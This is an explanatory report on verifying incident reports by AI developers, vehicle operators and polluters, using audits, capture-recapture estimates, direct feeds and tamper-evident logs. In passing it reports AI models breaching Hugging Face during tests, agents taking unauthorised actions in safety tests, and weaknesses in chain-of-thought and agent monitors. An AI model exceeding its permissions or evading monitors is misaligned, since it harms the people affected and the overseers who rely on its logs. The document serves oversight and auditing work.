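METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that worked from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. The team saw training measurements, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though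 Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests during METR's review. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what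 it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since a rival could learn a good deal from another company's training measurements. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. METR had no power to refuse them, whereas NHTSA can refuse a carmaker's request to keep part of a crash report confidential.

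Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader who relies only on the public figures can't rule out that the speed-up was small, and has to trust METR's judgement that it was larger.

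Even the choice of models can affect how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, which outsiders had no way to do before METR's report.

### Activity that nobody was watching

A company can disclose every incident it knows about and still leave out those it failed to detect. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic revealed this in its August report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier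 and revised a previous risk rating because of it. If Anthropic's records for those eleven months had shown no blocked requests from contractors, that would not have been evidence that contractors made no dangerous requests, because the filters were off.

OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, it used software to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The software covered "many" of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The result is therefore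 weaker evidence of how well they would detect new kinds of behaviour.

Partial coverage and imperfect detection together reduce the share of incidents a company finds. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its models' activity, and the monitor catches 70% of the incidents in that activity. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored 20%, the company finds 56% of all incidents. It could find more by scanning old logs, but a first scan with the same monitor would miss the same kinds of incidents.

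Detection also appears to be getting harder. Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

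The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how its models behave. *Deviant Machines*, a survey of the 2026 incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), warns that the cases on record depend on what companies disclose. A company that looks harder and publishes more will appear to have worse models, just as a carmaker with good telematics appears to have more crashes. OpenAI also disclosed its six incidents without a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks its models had run.

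The survey includes one case where the total number of runs is known, so an incident rate can be calculated. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with internet access switched on, and recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The tests were demanding, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

To tell whether a company concealed an incident or just wasn't looking, an auditor should ask which activity the company was monitoring on each date and when an employee first saw a sign of the incident. A company can't conceal what none of its staff knew, but it may have preferred not to know, so the auditor should also look for internal requests to widen the monitoring and the reasons for any refusal. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If it misses another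 incident there, it will be harder to blame a lack of monitoring.

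## Estimating how many incidents are missing

To estimate how many incidents an operator has left out, a reviewer needs a list that someone else compiled. Police, insurers, hospitals and courts keep records for their own purposes, and some of the events they record should also appear in the operator's reports.

### Matching reports to an outside list

The reviewer starts with the outside list, removes events that the operator had no duty to report, and looks for each remaining event in the operator's reports. If a city's police recorded 50 reportable robotaxi crashes and the operator reported 40 of them, its reports are about 80% complete.

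Matching records requires a date, a time, a place and something that identifies the vehicle or patient. Police files usually have all of these. Insurance claims add crashes that nobody reported to the police, and hospital records add injuries that only became apparent later. Complaints and court filings are fewer, but they may describe what the software did. A police officer may not know whether driver-assistance software was on, so for Level 2 cars the reviewer should ask the maker for the log of every crash on the list, not just those where the driver blamed the software.

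Starting from an operator's own reports can help identify the incidents they describe, but mostly can't show whether other incidents went unreported. For *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Electrek matched Tesla's redacted reports to news stories with the same city, time, vehicle and fatal outcome, and had identified nine crashes by October 2026. In one case, Electrek instead started from a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, and noticed that it was missing from the federal data. The crash appeared in the next release, so a reviewer should allow for delays before counting a report as missing.

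Outsiders also have less information for matching records than regulators do. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, though its own staff have the exact date and the full number.

No outside list is complete either. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a New Zealand study in which police records included fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants who went to hospital after a crash. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* notes, however, that police files in rich countries often include nearly all road deaths, so matching alone may be enough for fatal crashes there.

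*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest published comparison for AI companies, collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared them with the financial filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from before and after the event. Half of these incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors, so these figures don't measure how complete their incident reporting is. The comparison also matched types of risk rather than single events, so a general warning about security flaws could count as disclosure of a particular break-in.

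### The two-list estimate

Matching shows which of the police's crashes the operator left out, but some crashes will be missing from both lists. Ecologists have long estimated the size of animal populations by catching animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on lists:

estimated total = (operator's incidents × police incidents) ÷ incidents on both lists

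Suppose the operator reports 60 crashes, the police record 50, and 40 are on both lists. The operator reported 40 of the 50 crashes known to the police, or 80%. If it also reported 80% of the crashes the police missed, the total would be 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The two lists contain 70 different crashes, so about five would be on neither. With chance alone taken into account, the total could be anywhere from about 70 to 81.

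The estimate assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other crash to be on the second list. Severe crashes usually break this assumption, because the operator and the police are both unlikely to miss a crash with an ambulance and a deployed air bag. The table splits the same 60, 50 and 40 crashes by severity.

| | All crashes | Severe | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's list | 60 | 36 | 24 |
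| Police list | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| On both lists | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Two-list estimate | 75 | 40 | 60 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 100 crashes instead of 75 and lowers the operator's estimated completeness from 80% to 60%. The severe crashes had inflated the overlap, which made both lists look more complete than they were. Splitting the data helps, but it leaves few matches to work with. If three minor crashes had appeared on both lists instead of four, the estimate for minor crashes would be 80.

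The estimated total is also too low if an operator learns of crashes from the police. It is too high if one list leaves out crashes because they are on the other, so some obvious pairs of lists can't be used. For example, since June 2025 NHTSA has generally required only one company to report each crash, so two companies' reports will rarely overlap, even if both report everything they should.

Missed matches raise the estimated total. If 40 crashes are on both lists but wrong dates hide ten of them, the reviewer finds 30 and calculates 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. An operator that reported 80% of its crashes then appears to have reported 60%. A similar error may have affected Cruise's comparison of its robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the comparison may have counted some human crashes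 twice because their details did not match exactly across two datasets, which would have made Cruise look better by comparison. Nobody has shown that any double counting was deliberate, and an honest analyst could easily make the same mistake.

A reviewer should therefore have a second person check doubtful pairs, and calculate the total both with and without them.

### What published estimates found

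Published two-list estimates for automated vehicles or medical AI are hard to find, but NHTSA merged several lists when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 12 relevant crashes from drivers' complaints, 259 from Tesla, 10 from early-warning claims of death or injury, and 421 from Standing General Order reports and the media. After removing duplicates, NHTSA had 467.

These totals suggest that severity matters for Level 2 crashes too. Excluding the early-warning claims, which cover only deaths and injuries, the average crash was in 1.5 of the remaining sources and the average injury crash was in 1.8. But the summary doesn't include the number of crashes each pair of sources shared, so nobody can use it to estimate how many crashes are missing from every source. The sources also weren't independent, since Tesla supplied one and filed many of the reports in another.

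The closest well-documented use of two overlapping lists to estimate missing reports involves employers, who also report on themselves to a regulator. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared injuries that employers reported to the Swedish regulator in 2013 with injuries that workers reported to an insurer. It counted two reports about the same worker within seven days as one injury. The regulator's list had 70,063 injuries, the insurer's had 44,075, and 31,189 were on both. The plain formula gives a total of about 99,000 injuries, of which employers had reported about 71%. It puts about 16,000 on neither list, while the paper's mean estimate is 13,522.

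The insurer's list included an estimated 39% of injuries that needed no medical care and 84% of those that put someone in hospital. The employers' list varied much less with severity, from 70% to 79%. Estimating each level of severity separately therefore adds only about 300 injuries to the 16,000. The bias is serious only when both lists over-represent the same kinds of cases.

A third list lets the reviewer test for such links. The New Zealand study *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* combined insurance, hospital and police records. A model that treated the three sources as independent gave an estimate of about 190 missing crashes. The best-fitting model, which allowed for links between the hospital records and each of the other two sources, gave about 560. The researchers averaged several models to get an estimate of 477, which means that the three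 sources together held about 74% of all crashes. Reporting an estimate from one model without a range would have hidden most of this uncertainty.

### A test on AI agents' logs

In most studies nobody knows the true total, so nobody can check the estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, avoided this problem by replaying the recorded work of AI agents on a system that counted every action. Theodoro then repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that carried the activity logs. On average, about 7% of the actions in a run were missing from every log.

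The estimate combined two activity logs with a record of the system's final state, such as which files had changed. Each estimate came with a range meant to contain the true count 95% of the time. The range contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, and the central estimate was typically about four actions off in a run of more than 300. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

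Without the final state, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was off by an average of 54 actions. The same outages had removed the same actions from both activity logs, so the logs matched even though both were incomplete. A robotaxi auditor would have the same problem with two lists that both depend on the car's modem. Insurance claims would make a better second list because a crash that destroys the modem can still lead to a claim.

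Theodoro simulated other failures. When the activity logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true count only 19% of the time. The range was barely wider, so a reviewer would not have been able to tell from the result that anything was wrong. In one set of tests, matching actions by what they did instead of by an exact identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40%. A reviewer therefore has to find out how each list was made before trusting the estimate.

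Serial numbers can sometimes replace the estimate. If an operator numbers its incident tickets from 1 to 500 and hands over 470, then 30 are missing. But this works only for incidents that received a number. In a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the counter, the counter's range almost never contained the true total.

A suitable second list rarely exists for AI companies' own incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively in early 2026, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that they probably rely on many of the same news sources. A widely reported incident is therefore likely to enter both, and neither includes incidents that never become known outside the company. Reports collected directly from users would be more independent, but Dai and colleagues knew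 of no public system for this in mainstream use.

### Finding incidents in unlabelled records

Sometimes an outside list contains the incidents but doesn't identify them. Police files have this problem with driver-assistance software, and many also fail to record that a crash involved an animal. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, trained software on 4.9 million crash records from four states to recognise animal collisions from other details, such as the time of day. They then corrected for the software's errors. One such correction works like this:

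true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the software flags 9% of crash records as animal collisions, and it detects 85% of real animal collisions but wrongly flags 5% of other crashes, the true share of animal collisions is (9 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5), or 5%. If police labelled only 3% of the records as animal collisions, they missed two in five.

Within a single state, the method estimated the share to within 0.1 percentage points. Software trained on one state's records still ranked another state's records well, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. Applying the method to driver assistance would first require a large set of crashes for which it was known whether driver assistance was on. The method would fail if crashes with driver assistance on looked just like other crashes.

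### Comparing operators that report different shares

When firms report different shares of their incidents, the safer firm can appear to be the more dangerous one. Suppose firm A has two incidents per million miles and reports 90% of them, while firm B has four and reports 40%. Firm A publishes a rate of 1.8 and firm B a rate of 1.6, so firm A looks slightly worse despite having half as many incidents. Dividing each published rate by the share of incidents the firm reports recovers the true rates. If the reviewer knows only that firm B reports between 30% and 55% of its incidents, its true rate is between 2.9 and 5.3. Even the low end is above firm A's rate of 2, so firm A is still safer.

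Carmakers' crash data are missing incidents. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says that Tesla receives crash data from its cars wirelessly, while most of the other Level 2 makers the agency questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. According to Electrek, Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports. Some of that share must come from better data and some from Tesla's higher mileage, so it does not show that Tesla's software is worse. NHTSA examined the circumstances of individual crashes instead of relying on report counts.

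A list can also be more complete for some workers than for others. In the Swedish study, employers reported an estimated 72% of minor injuries to workers with secure jobs and 62% of those to workers with insecure ones. An employer with many temporary staff could therefore look safer than it was.

Reports can rise while incidents fall if the operator reports a larger share of them. An operator that has 100 incidents one year and reports 40% of them files 40 reports. If it has 75 the next year and reports 80%, it files 60. To tell better reporting from worse performance, the reviewer can match each year's reports to the same outside list of incidents and check whether the share of listed incidents that the operator reported rose. If deaths and air-bag crashes stay level per mile while reports of scrapes double, better reporting is the likelier cause. The reviewer may also be able to tell from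 the date when the operator installed new sensors or changed its procedures.

### Statistical signs in the operator's own data

Without an outside list of incidents, a reviewer can look for odd patterns in the operator's own data. These patterns can show where to investigate, but each can also have an innocent cause.

The first place to look for missing incidents is just below a reporting threshold. Some robotaxi crashes need no report if the firm expects $1,000 of damage or less. Suppose a firm's internal files contain 40 estimates between $900 and $1,000 and 12 between $1,000 and $1,100. If estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. The cluster could still have an innocent cause, since repair shops like round prices and a common part might cost $950. The reviewer can compare the estimates with the final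 invoices and check whether the cluster existed before NHTSA introduced the threshold in 2025.

A batch of late filings suggests that someone either held reports back or repaired a broken data feed. NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla sent some of its late reports in a single batch, which fits the data-collection fault the company blamed. Some batches are routine, because monthly reports are all due on the 15th. The reviewer should plot the date of each crash, the date an employee learned of it and the filing date. If a feed was repaired, employees should have learned of a group of crashes at about the same time, whereas reports held back will show a long gap between the date an employee learned of the crash and the filing date.

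A sudden fall in reported incidents after a rule change often has nothing to do with the operator. In 2013 North Dakota began requiring reports only for crashes that injured or killed someone, and reported collisions with wildlife fell 96%, from 3,488 a year to 133, according to Bello and colleagues. To check whether a new rule explains a fall, the reviewer can apply it to the old reports and count how many would still qualify. If 130 of the earlier 3,488 would have, the rule explains the fall, but if 600 would have, something else also changed.

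An operator that reports too few minor incidents for each severe one may be leaving out minor ones. NHTSA found that air bags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police, which implies between four and five crashes without a deployment for each one with. If a firm reports 90 crashes with deployments and 30 without, that ratio would predict about 410 without. But NHTSA also found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which an air bag or similar device deploys, so the company may not know about many of the others. The reporting rules can also lower the count of minor crashes, because makers of Level 2 cars don't have to report most of them.

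The ratio of minor to severe crashes also depends on the roads, since a fleet that drives mainly on motorways will have fewer scrapes and more violent crashes. Comparing ratios works best for robotaxi firms, which have to report many minor crashes and whose cars record them, but the reviewer should still use a ratio from similar streets. In medical data, deaths filed under another class can lower the count of severe incidents and make the ratio look normal.

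## Choosing auditors and collecting data directly

A reviewer who finds an odd pattern in an operator's data usually has to ask the operator to explain it. Overseers can rely less on that explanation if someone else checks the record, or if the data reach them without going through the operator. The best evidence on both remedies comes from pollution control, where researchers could compare official figures with independent measurements of the same air and water.

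### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Under the original scheme, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

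Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested different terms at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

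1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

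Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. These visits showed how inaccurate the auditors' figures were in each group.

| | Old system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

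Of the 34 audit firms in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for a firm to be less accurate at the plants that choose and pay it, though the study doesn't report any court ruling that an auditor meant to mislead.

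About six months after the last audits, plants with the new terms polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other group. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator mostly reserved closing plants and cutting off their power for those far above the limit.

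Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the new pay helped, but they had not randomised that change. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer.

Gujarat later adopted the cheaper part of the package. From January 2015 the regulator assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that on-site rechecks had still not begun four years later. Without rechecks, a plant can still bribe its assigned auditor.

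### Automated air monitors in China

Chinese city governments used to collect their own air-quality readings and send them to the central government, which judged city officials partly on the results. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened when 123 cities began sending readings from 654 stations to the central government in real time. The instruments measuring PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

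Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-switch average. Satellite measurements did not change, so the air had not suddenly got worse. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant rise. That fits a motive to lower the PM10 figures in particular, because more than 90% of the time PM10 determined the index used to judge cities.

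The researchers could test 74 cities individually. Reported pollution clearly rose in 33 of them, and by more than 75 micrograms in 12. The other 41 may have been reporting honestly all along. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. A jump doesn't prove what officials in that city intended.

Even with real-time data, officials could still lower a sensor's reading by spraying water near it. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* describes an allegation that officials in Xi'an had covered sensors with cotton. In 2016 the central government transferred control of the stations from the cities to six private firms. It selected the firms and covered their costs, much as the Gujarat researchers had done with auditors.

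*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that cities then began giving other work to the firms that monitored them. The chance that a city had awarded its own monitor a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, the stations reported less pollution while satellites showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid at least 65% of the improvement from outsourcing in the cities concerned. The evidence for collusion is statistical, and satellites measure pollution less precisely than ground stations, so the evidence does not prove a corrupt bargain in any one city. But it is a good reason to look at all the money an auditor receives from an operator, including consulting fees.

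### Which conditions carry over to AI

Both studies relied on someone being able to measure the same thing again. In Gujarat, a college could sample a chimney ten days after the auditor did. Nobody can repeat a robotaxi crash, but a second reviewer can read the same sensor data if the operator has kept it. Benchmark scores and medical accuracy figures are closer to the Gujarat case, since an outsider can rerun the test or recalculate the result.

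Gujarat's auditors also compared each reading with a numerical limit. An auditor checking an AI developer against its own safety framework may have to decide whether the developer kept a vague promise, and two honest auditors could disagree. A promise to publish a risk tier for every new model is much easier to check.

Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants doing similar work. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they would repeatedly audit the same few developers. Learning how a developer trains and monitors its models also takes time, so changing auditors every year could be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex businesses.

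Direct collection is easiest to extend to robotaxis, which already send detailed data to their operators. It would help less with a hospital's sepsis tool. A feed could give an overseer every score the software produced, but someone would still have to determine which patients developed sepsis.

In Gujarat, accurate information reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on it. An AI audit is unlikely to have a similar effect if the agency files it without reading it.

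### The Illinois audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in January 2028. They apply to developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

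In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. Gujarat's old scheme used the same arrangement and produced false reports, despite safeguards against conflicts of interest. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. This should exclude shareholders, but an auditor with no shares may still want to be hired again next year.

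The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework. According to Carahsoft, a summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the officials receive only the redacted version, they can't tell whether the missing passages contain trade secrets or bad findings.

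AI audits may still turn out better than Gujarat's, because an auditor with a few famous clients has a reputation to lose and outsiders can read at least part of its report. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

Illinois could fix much of this without paying for the audits itself. Developers could pay a set fee into a fund, and a state office could assign each developer an accredited auditor for, say, three years. A second auditor could recheck a sample of the files. The state could also ban auditors from selling other services to the developer they audit during the assignment and for some time afterwards. The main obstacle is the shortage of auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out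 that the 2028 start leaves only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### Evaluators inside AI companies, and insurers

An outside evaluator can also work inside a company by agreement, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. METR charged no fee, which removed most of the conflict of interest found in Gujarat, but Anthropic still controlled what METR could see and publish. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company harshly if it depends on that company's permission.

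Such an evaluator can see things that an annual audit might miss, including unreleased models and staff discussions. A regulator could make the arrangement more reliable by guaranteeing the evaluator's access and receiving the unredacted report. The company could still remove technical details from the public version, but not the evaluator's conclusion or the list of requests the company had refused.

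Insurers could also provide checks. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test AI systems, or require tests, before covering them, and that they encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. An insurer loses money if it believes a flattering record, so it has more reason than the operator to choose a strict auditor. But an insurer competing for customers may accept a weak audit, and it has little reason to publish what it learns. Several contributors to Trout and colleagues' report work for insurers or for a company that insures AI, so they stand to gain from this market.

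### Crash recorders and direct feeds from vehicles

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. US rules specify what these recorders must store but do not require carmakers to install them. The required data don't include whether driver-assistance software was on, so police who download the data may not be able to tell whether the software was driving.

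United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and applies in Europe and Japan among other places, requires the car to keep a separate record of when the system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over. This record could settle many disputes over who was in control, though it doesn't include camera footage.

The carmaker builds these recorders, the buyer pays for them in the price of the car, and no one appoints an auditor. In the United States the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so an investigator generally needs that person's consent or a legal order to obtain them, and most of the data never become public. A recorder is therefore useful after someone has noticed a crash, but a regulator can't rely on it to learn that a crash has happened.

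With a direct feed, a car would send NHTSA a short message whenever an air bag deploys, giving the time, the place, the software version and whether the system was on in the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA would know about the crash within minutes and could check five days later whether the maker's report had arrived. The maker could no longer avoid notice of a crash by not collecting the signal, a gap that federal investigators found in Ford's telematics. The feed would still miss crashes that destroy the car's modem and mild ones in which no air bag deploys.

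### Tamper-evident logs

An operator that keeps its own log can edit it before anyone asks to see it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry, a short code that changes with almost any change to the text. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 41.

The operator could get around this by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, the operator can send the latest hash to a regulator each night. The regulator learns nothing about the log's contents from the hash, but if it later requests the log, it can recalculate the chain and compare the result with the hashes it has received. Someone could still change an entry before the operator sends that night's hash, so sending hashes more often leaves less time for editing.

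The method protects only what someone has written down. It would not have made Cruise's staff mention in their crash report that the car had dragged a pedestrian, although it could have shown whether anyone later changed the files. It also can't detect an AI agent's action that was never logged.

The table compares the main arrangements. Its last row describes a log that the operator keeps, with codes sent to a regulator each night. No rule discussed here requires this arrangement.

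| | Who pays | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Evidence of compliance with the developer's framework | Summary and redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, apart from free use of AI | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | What Anthropic agrees to show | METR's report, with redactions by Anthropic |
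| US crash recorder | Carmaker, then buyer | Nobody; investigators request access | A few seconds around the crash | Usually nothing |
| Tamper-evident log | Operator | Regulator | The log, on request | Hashes, if the regulator publishes them |

### NHTSA's case against verification

In 2026 two commenters asked NHTSA to add some form of independent verification to its crash reports, but it declined. It said companies must report even unverified allegations because checking each crash first would delay important information. It also said that verification would increase the burden on companies, and that "cryptographic audit ledgers" were outside the scope of a reporting scheme. The agency added that it also reads police reports, news stories and complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should, and that it investigates further where necessary.

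The argument about delay is sound if a company must wait for an auditor's approval before it files, but it doesn't apply to checks made afterwards. Gujarat's colleges repeated readings after the auditors' visits, and NHTSA could likewise accept a report on day five and have someone compare it with the car's data a month later. A direct feed would be faster than the current system.

The burden depends on how many reports someone checks. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year and estimates that the whole scheme takes companies about 19,200 hours. The table assumes that each recheck takes eight hours and that a company has shaded ten of its reports in a year. The last column shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one of the ten.

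| Share of reports rechecked | Reports | Hours of work | Increase over the current burden | Chance of picking a shaded report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460 | 3,700 | 19% | 40% |
| 10% | 910 | 7,300 | 38% | 65% |
| 20% | 1,830 | 14,600 | 76% | 89% |

Checking one report in five, as in Gujarat, would be expensive. Checking one in 20 would cost much less and would still estimate the share of reports with serious omissions to within about three percentage points, if the true share were 10%. NHTSA could reduce the cost further by checking more reports of severe crashes and fewer of minor ones. These checks would not find crashes that a company never reported, which can only be found by using a list of crashes from an outside source.

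NHTSA's other sources are valuable, as the Cruise case showed when the agency obtained the full video. But police and journalists often can't tell whether Level 2 software was on. The objection about scope is a fair reason not to add new technical standards through a paperwork renewal. It does not apply to the separate regulation NHTSA is planning, where the agency could consider those standards properly.

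### Trade secrets and patient privacy

Crash logs and training records can help a company's rivals. This is a good reason to limit publication, but a weaker reason to deny access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. NHTSA already receives the confidential parts of crash reports without publishing them.

When an auditor's access is confidential, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence they can't see. A second auditor with the same access would help more than a longer public report with most of its evidence blacked out. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving such confidential material to state governments, so a state deciding whether to allow robotaxis may have to collect its own data.

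Patient records need stronger protection, since a leak can harm people who had no part in buying the software. This protection makes an audit slower and less detailed, but seldom impossible. US privacy law allows hospitals to share records with agencies that oversee health care, and an auditor can often work on the hospital's computers and take away only totals. For a sepsis tool, these might be the number of cases and the number of alerts that came before a clinician acted. In a small hospital, even a total of one death could identify the patient, so the auditor may have to combine data from several months or hospitals.

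### Changing what gets recorded

Operators can also respond to better checks by changing what gets recorded. This objection is harder to answer, because an honest auditor and an unbroken log are little help if the sensor was off.

American air monitoring has had a similar problem with the timing of samples. Some monitors run only once every six days on a published schedule, and *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The paper tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern suggests that operators acted strategically, but it doesn't prove what any of them intended.

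An AI company could do something similar by moving risky tests to systems it doesn't monitor, or by keeping logs for only 30 days when audits happen once a year. A carmaker could stop collecting a signal and say it wanted to save money on data. Any of these changes might be honest. An overseer can make such changes harder to carry out by specifying which signals the operator must record and for how long, and by requiring notice before the operator changes them. Unannounced checks also make it harder for operators to behave well only on the day of the audit.

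The overseer should also collect a record of outages and compare it with events that outsiders reported. Suppose a fleet's logging system is down 2% of the time, and insurers have claims for 50 of the fleet's crashes. About one of those crashes should fall in an outage by chance. If eight do, the reviewer should check when each outage began, because a crash can cause an outage by breaking a modem but can't cause one that started an hour earlier.

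## Setting penalties and protections for honest reporting

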